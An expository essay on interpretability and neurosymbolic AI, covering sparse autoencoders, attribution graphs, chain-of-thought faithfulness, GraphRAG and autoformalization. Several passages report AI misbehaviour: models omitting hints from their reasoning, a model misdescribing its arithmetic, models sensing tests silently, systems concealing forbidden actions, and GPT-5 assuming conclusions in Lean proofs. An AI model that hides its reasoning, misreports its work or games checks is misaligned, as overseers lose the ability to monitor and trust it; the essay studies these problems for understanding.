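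Such clashes are rare if the topics are rare. If each topic appears independently in 1% of articles, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. The network can represent a third topic with very little loss of accuracy, but the value of unit 2, viewed alone, rises with cookery and falls with football. A layer with thousands of units can represent many times more features than it has units, as long as few features are active at once.

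### Recovering the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to copy the activations of the first. It has many more units than the layer it copies, and its training penalises it for using many of them at once, so it learns to describe each set of activations with a few units. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would have a unit for each of the table's three rows. Researchers would still have to name each unit by looking at the articles that switch it on, which raises the same labelling problem as any named symbol.

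In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on one layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, the model kept mentioning the bridge. This is better evidence than a label based on the text that activates the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. But about 65% of the features never switched on in a large sample of text. The rest accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations. The model could list all of London's boroughs, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

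The unexplained variation does more damage than the percentage suggests. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), when the autoencoder's copy replaces the original activations, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This is the effect of one autoencoder in one layer, and tracing a chain of steps would require several. The figures are extrapolations about the autoencoders of 2024. Other researchers replied that it is difficult to convert the loss into an equivalent amount of computing power, but they agreed that the usual way of reporting the loss made it look too small.

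### Following one answer through the network

Features provide the terms for a trace, but a trace also needs steps. Two 2025 papers from Anthropic, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a way to look for those steps. The researchers built a substitute for much of the model from features that feed into one another. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced the next word.

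Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This trace resembles the one MYCIN's HOW command gave a doctor, with a named intermediate conclusion between the question and the answer. MYCIN could look up its intermediate conclusions, but the researchers had to infer the model's and confirm them by experiment.

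The substitute picked the same next word as the original model only about half the time. To account for a particular answer exactly, the researchers had to add error terms, which stand for whatever the features missed and have no interpretation. The graphs also took the model's attention patterns as given, so they couldn't show why the model used one earlier word and ignored another. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyze. A bank would struggle to use this method to explain every refusal, and it couldn't give an explanation to applicants whose graphs made no sense.

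### Whether neurons need untangling

Some of this difficulty may come from the tools. Nick Cammarata, who helped introduce the idea of superposition in 2020, thinks researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons can be interpreted without an autoencoder.

A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. When a neuron's jobs seem unrelated, the way it developed often explains the connection. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and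 eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had made for unrelated reasons. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. If this result holds up, much of the difficulty in interpreting that layer came from the network's particular design rather than from the photographs.

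Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses are included. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) summarises another Goodfire result that supports the essay, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. But the writer points out that the field began partly to anticipate problems in untested situations. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may be wrong on an unusual prompt, where a safety inspector most needs it to be right.

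Cammarata's results are the most direct evidence so far that the regularities of a rich domain do divide into parts people can name. But they don't yet make a whole network readable. A large language model has well over a million neurons, so even 3% of them is tens of thousands, and a list of named neurons doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer.

### Whether networks contain symbols

If a network arranged its features by rules like those of grammar or logic, its reasoning might be far easier to follow. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that human thought must be structured this way. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbolic system that can handle one sentence can automatically handle the other, because it builds both from the same parts with the same rule, whereas a network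 might learn only one of them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks without this systematicity are poor models of the mind, and that if networks have it because they carry out symbolic rules, connectionism describes only the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs. According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics replied that this argument underestimated how systematic specialised networks could be and overestimated how systematic people are.

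Smolensky gave a more constructive answer in 1990 by showing how vectors could hold symbolic structure. Merely adding the vectors for words loses their order. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both contain the sum (4, 3). Smolensky's tensor product representation gives each role in the sentence a vector too, and multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the two nouns in "cats chase dogs" work out as follows:

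- Cats as subject: 1 × (1, 1) and 2 × (1, 1), which gives 1, 1, 2, 2
- Dogs as object: 3 × (1, −1) and 1 × (1, −1), which gives 3, −3, 1, −1
- Sum: 4, −2, 3, 1

"Dogs chase cats" gives 4, 2, 3, −1 instead, so the encoding preserves word order. To find the subject of the first sentence, one multiplies each pair of numbers by the subject role, adds, and divides by two. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for "cats". That vector is not visible in 4, −2, 3, 1, but the arithmetic recovers it exactly.

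Smolensky proposed this as a way to design networks. Decades later, with Smolensky as a co-author, McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training alone. Their procedure, called DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers guess which roles a network uses. In a list of letters, for instance, a letter's role might be its position from the left, its position from the right, or both.
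2. They train a tensor product formula to imitate the vectors that the network produces for each input.
3. They put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own and check whether it still gives the right output.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The formula worked almost perfectly when it used each letter's position from both ends of the list. Across 12 combinations of task and network design, the lowest average success rate was 97.3%, and all the others were above 99%. A formula that recorded which letters were present but not their order failed on these tasks, though it worked well for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Having more numbers to adjust doesn't alone explain the fit, since a scheme with 729 roles did worse than the best one, which had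 21.

The same approach gave close approximations for seven language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. McCoy and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS most thoroughly, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit a model's internal representation of a sentence. After they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for combinations of word and role that were missing from the examples used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject.

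This is strong evidence that networks hold something like symbols, at least for inputs whose structure people already know how to describe. The researchers had to supply the roles, and nobody has a list of roles for the contents of a photograph. They also don't claim to explain how the network produces these vectors, and they leave unchanged the rest of the network, which turns the vectors into an answer. DISCOVER therefore makes one moment in the computation readable, like a single line of the bank's trace without the rules before and after it.

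In a 2025 review, Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbols describe the problem a network has to solve, and that the network approximates the solution by other means. They note that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had grammatical structures found nowhere in its training text, so networks can be productive in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. But changes in capitalisation or tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. If they are right, an auditor who read only the symbolic description would be misled where the approximation fails.

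### Replacing attention heads with Python programs

A stricter test of a readable description is whether it can replace the part of the network it describes. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) applies this test to attention heads, which determine how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. A head's description might be a rule such as "attend to the previous word" or "attend to the first word of the text".

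Researchers ran four language models on simple children's stories and recorded the pattern of every attention head. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest connections and asked it to write a Python program that would predict the pattern from the text alone. Claude could revise each program once, after feedback on its best and worst predictions. The 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150 in total.

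A program's score measures how closely its predicted attention pattern overlaps with the head's real one. Suppose a head gives three words 70%, 20% and 10% of its attention, and the program predicts 60%, 40% and 0%. The smaller numbers for each word add up to 80 and the larger ones to 120, so the score is 80/120, or 67%. Average scores for the best programs were roughly between 60% and 80% in the three models that read from left to right. They were lower for BERT, an older model that reads in both directions.

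Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads (36 of the 144 in GPT-2) raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so a 16% rise is like going from choosing between 10 equally likely tokens to choosing between 11.6. On six tests of science and everyday reasoning, the models performed about as well as before with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced.

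However, many of these heads had little effect. Most attended mainly to the first word of the text, and on the reasoning tests, deleting heads from GPT-2 did about as little harm as replacing them with programs until roughly half were gone. In TinyLlama, this was true up to about a third. The programs did better than deletion only once replacement reached more important heads, which the programs also matched less well. The best program for a head was nearly always one that Claude had written for a different head, so it may fit the head without explaining how it works.

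A program also specifies only where a head attends. Learned weights still determine what the head passes on from those words and what the layers between the heads compute. Some programs could call spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical analysis usually comes from a neural network. So the result shows that some of a network's attention patterns can be written as readable code, but most of the computation remains unexplained.

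### A language model that reads weights

An AI model may be able to read a network's weights and work out what the network does. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of other networks and asked what they did. Without using any tools, Astra recognized from one network's 17,253 weights that it had been trained to play the video game Breakout, and put its confidence at 99%. It named the right game for all four networks in this experiment.

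Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the task was easier than it sounds, because the networks' inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of Python were enough to turn the first layer into a heat map in which Breakout's paddle shows up as a line along the bottom. Astra failed all four times it had to tell from the weights alone which of two language models had been trained to flatter its users. It was right all three times after the researchers also let it see attention patterns, but Maier (2026) calculates in *Weight-Space Programming* that guessing would do the same one time in eight.

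In the most impressive experiment, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself while working on mathematics. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the outputs of two layers and subtracted it from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that finding the edit took 158 turns, 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours. The edit reduced the repetition but added no mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve a small Gemma model that rarely repeats itself, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

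This repair gave people an explanation they could check. "This direction makes the model repeat itself" is a short claim about an identifiable part of the network, and anyone can test it by subtracting the direction and counting the loops, without trusting Astra's account of how it found the answer. But the claim only explains a fault. It doesn't explain how the repaired model solves a particular equation.

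Without such an experiment, an explanation from Astra is like the opinion of a physician who can't say how they reached a diagnosis. It may be right, but the reader can't follow it step by step. It also comes from a network much larger and harder to interpret than the one it describes. A network like Astra provides a trace only when it breaks its explanation into claims that a person can test separately.

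Language models can also write a network's weights directly, which avoids having to interpret them afterwards. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without any fitting procedure. Claude built it largely from parts with evident purposes, such as detectors for lines, loops and corners. Three attempts scored between 88.3% and 91.3%, about as well as ordinary training does after 50 small steps. Ordinary training can keep improving the network well past that point, but it doesn't label what the later changes do.

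### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn something new from a network. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. One study found that its internal activations contained many of the concepts in Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, such as material and king safety. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts that human players lack.

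"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" (Schut et al., 2023) compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a given position with an inferior one. It then looks for a direction in the network's activations that is consistently stronger along the better line. It keeps a direction only if a weaker version of the network can learn the idea it represents from example positions, which suggests that the idea can be taught, and if the idea is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

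Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before, though some improved much more than others. The study had only four players, and practice may account for part of the gain.

The grandmasters learned from examples, because the concepts had no names or definitions. They could comment on why a move was strong, but there was no guarantee that their reasons matched how the network had chosen it. They acquired a skill from a machine without anyone having to put it into words, which fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. The study shows that people can learn at least some of a network's knowledge. An auditor needs more than this, because a grandmaster who plays the right move still can't show anyone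 the rule behind it.

### Reasoning written out in words

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in sentences anybody can read. This text looks like a trace, but it may not describe the process that produced the answer.

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs showed a case in which a model misreported its own computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the approximate size of the answer while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from text written by people, while training had favoured a different method for doing the addition itself.

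That explanation came after the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the text becomes part of the model's input and can serve as working memory. To test its faithfulness, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model chooses B without the hint and C with it, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. If 200 answers change in this way and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the model's faithfulness rate on this test is 25%.

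*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The accounts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so they weren't merely abbreviated. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

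These models are long out of date, and the hints were simple enough to use without any written working. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR used hints so complicated that a model had to work through them to benefit, and the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. So written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without it, which may not be the case for a short decision about a loan.

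*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, they need it for fewer tasks and have more opportunities to leave something out of what they write.

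### Anthropic stops aiming for a complete account

One response is to translate the unwritten part into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a set of activations in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Researchers train the two copies together, rewarding descriptions that carry enough information for the reconstruction.

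In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers had to confirm such findings by other methods because nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true or even readable. A description might contain a false statement and still enable a good reconstruction. It also summarizes the model's state at only one moment, and doesn't show how the model reached that state.

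Anthropic's interpretability team now gives tools of this kind priority over its long-term programme of breaking networks down into interpretable parts and describing how those parts work together. Jack Lindsey announced the shift on 3 December 2026. The team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be feasible.

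Lindsey's other reasons are about urgency. Monitoring a model through its outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as the model does more of its work internally. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know what led to such behaviour. An explanation of one incident this month would help them more than an explanation of the whole network in ten years.

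A year earlier, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from what it called "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems. Two leading teams reached similar decisions after years of trying, which is good evidence that a full trace of a large network is a long way off, though not that one is impossible. Cammarata's essay shows that some researchers have become more hopeful over the same period. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on the new translation tools on its deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

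## Systems that combine neural and symbolic parts

Another way to get a trace is to build part of a system from explicit facts and rules from the start, and use a neural network for the rest. Such a system, often called neurosymbolic, has a readable trace only for its symbolic part. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that the trace is faithful to the symbolic reasoning but doesn't explain how the network produced the symbols that reasoning starts from.

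Surveys often classify hybrids by which part helps the other, as Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) do in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. For someone who has to check a decision, it is more useful to ask where the trace begins and ends:

| Design | Trace begins | Trace ends | Errors it exposes | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise, then reason | After the network has named what it sees | At the decision | A bad rule | A wrongly recognised object |
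| Look up facts, then write | At the stored facts and their sources | When the language model receives them | A false or irrelevant fact | Misuse of the facts in the answer |
| Translate, then solve | After the translation | At the solver's answer | A strange rule or assumption | A plausible mistranslation |
| Propose, then check | At the axioms | At the theorem | Any invalid step | A theorem that states the wrong thing |
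| Fixed procedure, with a network doing some steps | When the case opens | When it closes | A skipped or misplaced step | Poor judgement within a step |

### When the trace starts after recognition

Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes a weld inspection project announced in November 2026. Neural networks will detect cracks, porosity and other defects in images, and a knowledge graph of welding rules will link each defect to likely causes. If the network detects porosity, for example, the system might trace it to an electrode that moved too fast and suggest a change for the welder to check. But if the network misclassifies a crack as porosity, the system will give a clear explanation of the wrong defect.

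A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and still make the right decisions. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. If training rewards only the decision to stop, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so tests of its behaviour miss the error. The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

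Adding a rule doesn't necessarily prevent what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies its training objective while misreading its inputs. Suppose a network has to read three handwritten digits, and its only training signal is that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

One remedy is to have people label the intermediate concepts in the training data, so that the network has to learn "pedestrian" and "red light" separately. This takes a lot of work, and somebody must first choose the concepts. Developers can instead use an existing model to label the concepts, but Marra and colleagues warn that the new system may inherit that model's errors.

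Readable symbols in the middle of a system also let people correct it before it acts. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* gives the example of a customer-service system that calculates a refund. If the amount appears as a separate value on which the payment depends, an employee can inspect and change it before the company pays. The paper recommends several such checkpoints, because a single one may reveal a wrong value without showing which earlier step caused it.

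### Looking up facts in a graph

A language model can answer questions about documents it wasn't trained on if another program first finds the relevant passages. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector. It also turns the question into a vector, then gives the language model the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

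This can fail when the answer is spread over several passages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, mention a question about who founded the company Kjaer Weis and where that person was born. A passage about the founder's birth might not mention the company, so it might not look relevant. Graph-based retrieval, or GraphRAG, adds the missing links:

1. A language model reads every passage and extracts facts, such as "company, founded by, person" and "person, born in, city".
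2. A program joins these facts into a knowledge graph, in which both facts meet at the founder.
3. When a question arrives, the program finds the things it mentions in the graph and follows the links from them.
4. The program gives the language model the facts it reached, the passages they came from, or both.
5. The language model writes the answer.

An auditor can read which facts the program retrieved and trace them to their sources, but there is no such record of how the language model produced its answer. The model might ignore the facts and answer from what it learned in training. The auditor could test for this by changing a fact, asking again and seeing whether the answer changes, much as researchers use hints to test written reasoning.

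Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared several versions using the same documents and the same small language model. HippoRAG2, in the last column, uses a graph to choose passages but gives the language model the original text:

| Test | Ordinary RAG | Graph facts only | Graph facts and their text | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, mostly one fact (F1) | 64.8 | 34.3 | 50.3 | 61.0 |
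| HotpotQA, several facts (F1) | 60.0 | 25.0 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG, several facts (% correct) | 67.0 | 41.2 | 48.5 | 70.3 |

F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, up to 100. The most readable version, which gave the language model only named facts, did worst on all three tests. Much of the problem was information lost in extraction, since only about 66% of the answers for the first two tests appeared anywhere in the graph. The graph helped when it served as an index to ordinary text, but only by about three F1 points.

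Another version, which retrieved summaries of large parts of the graph, scored 53% on questions about the timing of events, compared with 31% for ordinary RAG. But it did worse on questions that had no answer in the documents. The language model was supposed to point out that the answer was missing, and it did so only 19% of the time with the summaries, compared with 96% with ordinary RAG.

Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about old novels. On simple facts, ordinary RAG scored 60.9% and HippoRAG2 60.1%. On questions that required connecting several facts, HippoRAG2 scored 53.4% and ordinary RAG 42.9%, though two other graph methods scored below 39%. Ordinary RAG gave the language model an average of 879 tokens per question, HippoRAG2 about 1,000, and one version of Microsoft's GraphRAG almost 39,000. Following more links can also bring in irrelevant material. *LinearRAG*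 (2025) reports relevance scores of 37% to 55% for the text that graph methods retrieved, against 63% for ordinary RAG. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the effects of climate change leads, through weak links, to passages on economic policy.

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The best graph method beat ordinary RAG by an average of 27.2 points on questions that needed several facts, but by only 0.5 points on general questions. The comparison somewhat favours graphs, because it sets the best of five graph methods against a single ordinary one. The ordinary system also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so if the graphs covered a smaller collection, the graph methods had an easier search.

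Fan and colleagues also tested language models that could search repeatedly, using each result to decide what to look for next. In systems trained to search this way, the graph's average lead fell from 14.7 points with a model of 3 billion weights to 9.8 points with one of 7 billion. In another design, it fell only from 7.8 to 7.2 points as the model grew from 7 billion weights to 32 billion. The leading models of late 2026 are much larger, and a graph may help them even less in finding the answer, though a company might still want one for its record of sources.

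### How good are automatically extracted graphs?

In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to make extraction more reliable with a specialised network of only 80 million weights. They trained it on medical abstracts about diabetes, combined with 28,533 facts from an expert-made medical vocabulary. During training they hid the last part of a fact, such as "obesity" in "fatty liver disease, associated with, obesity", and the network learned to predict it from the rest of the fact and the surrounding text.

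To extract new facts, the network predicts 20 likely tokens for a missing ending, and a language model combines some of them into a term. A filter then discards any fact that isn't similar enough to its source text. This reduced about 1.76 million candidates to 109,293 different facts. Each fact is linked to its source text so that readers can check it.

Checking that many facts by hand would take years, so the researchers used language models as judges. A judge received a fact and its source text, and decided whether the text supported the fact. These are the shares that two judges accepted:

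| Model that extracted the facts | Qwen3-32B as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GraphMERT | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.4% | 73.3% |

GraphMERT clearly beat Qwen3-32B, a general language model about 400 times its size. The comparison with Grok 4 Fast, which is far larger still, depends on the judge. Gemini's ratings were unclear for 19% of Grok's facts, and without such cases, Grok leads GraphMERT by about 90% to 81%.

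In a second check, Qwen and Gemini judged whether each fact used its relation properly. Qwen accepted 69% of GraphMERT's facts but only 53% of those from the expert-made vocabulary, while Gemini accepted 81% and 83%. Qwen is a poor measure of accuracy if it accepts barely half of the experts' own facts, so these scores don't show how many of GraphMERT's facts are correct. On 69 medical questions, a language model with GraphMERT's graph answered 59.4% correctly, compared with 50.2% for one with Qwen's graph, a difference of about six questions.

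Some of GraphMERT's mistakes, like DBpedia's, would be obvious to an informed reader but not to an inference engine. One was "diabetes mellitus, cause of, tuberculosis". Diabetes raises the risk of tuberculosis, but a bacterium causes it.

### A valid deduction from a mistranslated policy

A language model can also leave the reasoning to a symbolic solver. The model translates a text into logic, which researchers call autoformalization, and the solver works out what follows. Suppose a company's policy is that employees with five years' service are entitled to a sabbatical, provided that their manager approves. Maria has worked there for six years, but her manager has refused. The language model produces this translation:

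- Fact 1: Maria, years of service, 6
- Fact 2: Maria, manager's decision, refused
- Rule: If an employee has at least five years of service, then the employee is entitled to a sabbatical.

The solver applies the rule to fact 1 and concludes that Maria is entitled to a sabbatical. The deduction is valid and the trace is complete and faithful, but the answer is wrong because the language model left out the approval condition. A careful reader might wonder why the solver never used fact 2, but the only sure way to find the mistake is to compare the rule with the written policy. That is much harder for a whole staff handbook than for one sentence.

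The faulty rule also gives the right answer for everyone whose manager approved. If managers approve 95 out of 100 requests from people with enough service, the system would score 95% on a test of those requests. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the weaknesses of the usual test of translations, which checks whether the solver reaches the right verdict.

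Brunello and colleagues separate choosing a vocabulary from translating, since even a good translator can't express a condition that the ontology has no entry for. They found no study that directly measures whether a system has chosen a good vocabulary.

Some mistakes are easier to catch. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that a solver can't run, such as one with a missing bracket, from those that run but have the wrong meaning, such as the sabbatical rule. Only the first kind produces an error message. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that inconsistent names can also cause mistakes, since a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated.

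Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for errors in the translation of 303 English logic problems into the proof language Lean. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated the problems and tried to prove each conclusion true or false. When a model did both jobs in one pass, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of what it wrote. With a free choice of answer, the models were right on 85% to 87% of one set of problems and 70% to 72% of the other. In most of the remaining cases, they failed to settle the problem rather than reaching a false conclusion.

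The researchers had another language model examine 124 wrong answers from these single-pass runs, and it found a faulty translation in 29 (23%). A valid proof from a correct translation shouldn't give a wrong answer, so in the other 95 cases the second model may have missed a translation error, or the problem may have been faulty. At least seven problems contained contradictory premises, from which one can prove anything.

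Results changed when the researchers fixed the translation in place before asking for a proof. GPT-5 added assumptions in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%). In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, it assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A program can catch added assumptions by comparing the assumptions before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1 rarely altered a fixed translation, but it sometimes made mistakes when translating, which such a comparison can't reveal. In one single-pass run, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error.

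Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may make fewer errors. But the solver never receives the English text, so it can't detect these errors however good the model is.

### Why a checked proof needs no trust in its author

Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can check that they are 89 and 97 with one multiplication. The check is the same whether someone found the factors by skill, by luck or with software that nobody understands.

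AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, applies the same idea to mathematics. A neural network proposes steps and lemmas (intermediate results), and Lean checks them. A bad proposal wastes time, but no proposal enters a finished proof unless Lean accepts it. As with the Riemann proof, a mathematician has to trust Lean, the axioms and the statement of the theorem, but not the network.

The statement must be checked separately from the proof, as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero showed. For example, the square root of x² is x when x is zero or positive, but not when x = −3, since the square root of 9 is 3. If someone wants a result about all real numbers but accidentally writes one about non-negative numbers, Lean will correctly accept a proof of the narrower result. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found mistakes of this kind in a well-known set of test problems, where some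 formal statements left out part of the original problem or added a helpful assumption. A model that proved the easier version still received full credit.

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) note in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular lemma. This doesn't weaken the proof, though a mathematician might find an explanation useful. In the related program AlphaGo, the checker covers less. The rules of Go prevent the program from making an illegal move, but it still relies on the network to judge whether a legal move is good.

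Outside mathematics, a checker can often enforce a few important requirements. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM, computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri gives the example of a bank transfer: money that leaves one account must always appear in another, even if a neural network helps to run the system. A checker could block any transfer that broke this rule, but it couldn't check whether the customer had wanted to send the money. For robots and vehicles, engineers use a similar checker called a shield, which blocks actions that a formal rule forbids. Its guarantee depends on the system perceiving its surroundings correctly.

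### Marking the guaranteed parts of a record

A single decision can involve several of these designs, so its record may mix exact steps with plausible guesses. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes that the record label which steps are exact and which are guesses. The paper considers how a drug manufacturer investigates problems such as a contaminated raw material. An explicit model of the procedure determines which step comes next, and a language model carries out the steps that require reading and judgement.

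For example, the language model might have to grade the contamination as minor, major or critical. A checking program accepts only those three grades, and makes sure that a critical grade leads to a report to the regulator. If an answer breaks a rule, the program explains the problem to the language model and asks again. An audit record for this step could look like this:

| Entry | Where it comes from | Status |
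|---|---|---|
| The grading took place at the required point | Model of the procedure | Guaranteed |
| The grade was one of the three allowed | Checking program | Guaranteed |
| The contamination was "major" because it affected only one batch | Language model's explanation | Reconstructed |

The labels would stop an auditor from giving the last entry the same weight as the other two. They wouldn't make that entry more reliable, though it probably matters most to patients. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that a program can't formally verify the most useful requirements, such as that a remedy deals with the real cause of a problem. They suggest sending a case to a person when the language model is too uncertain. Their paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that the whole design works in practice.

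Explanation has not been a priority for most people who build hybrid systems. Colelough and Regli reviewed 167 publications from 2020 to 2024, and only 28% dealt with explainability, according to Rombach and colleagues. That figure includes papers regardless of how good their explanations were. Another review, *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), rated most of the significant papers it covered as low or medium-low in explainability.

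### The case for hybrids and the doubts

Chiatti and colleagues regard hybrids as essential to trustworthy AI and argue that they are already common. Their examples include the Alpha programs and language models that call calculators, databases or code interpreters. Marra and colleagues add that explicit rules can help a system handle unfamiliar cases. In one experiment, hybrids trained on sums with short numbers did better on longer numbers than purely neural systems did. Marra and colleagues also suggest that hybrids could use smaller networks and less data, since a network doesn't have to learn what the rules already contain.

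The most common objection to hybrid systems is that most don't scale. Belova and colleagues, who want hybrids to succeed, think this is why the field has not fulfilled its promise. Exact reasoning about uncertain symbols can also be extremely slow, because there can be so many possible combinations to consider. Marra and colleagues answer that approximate methods can often avoid most of this work, and that some guarantee limits on the error.

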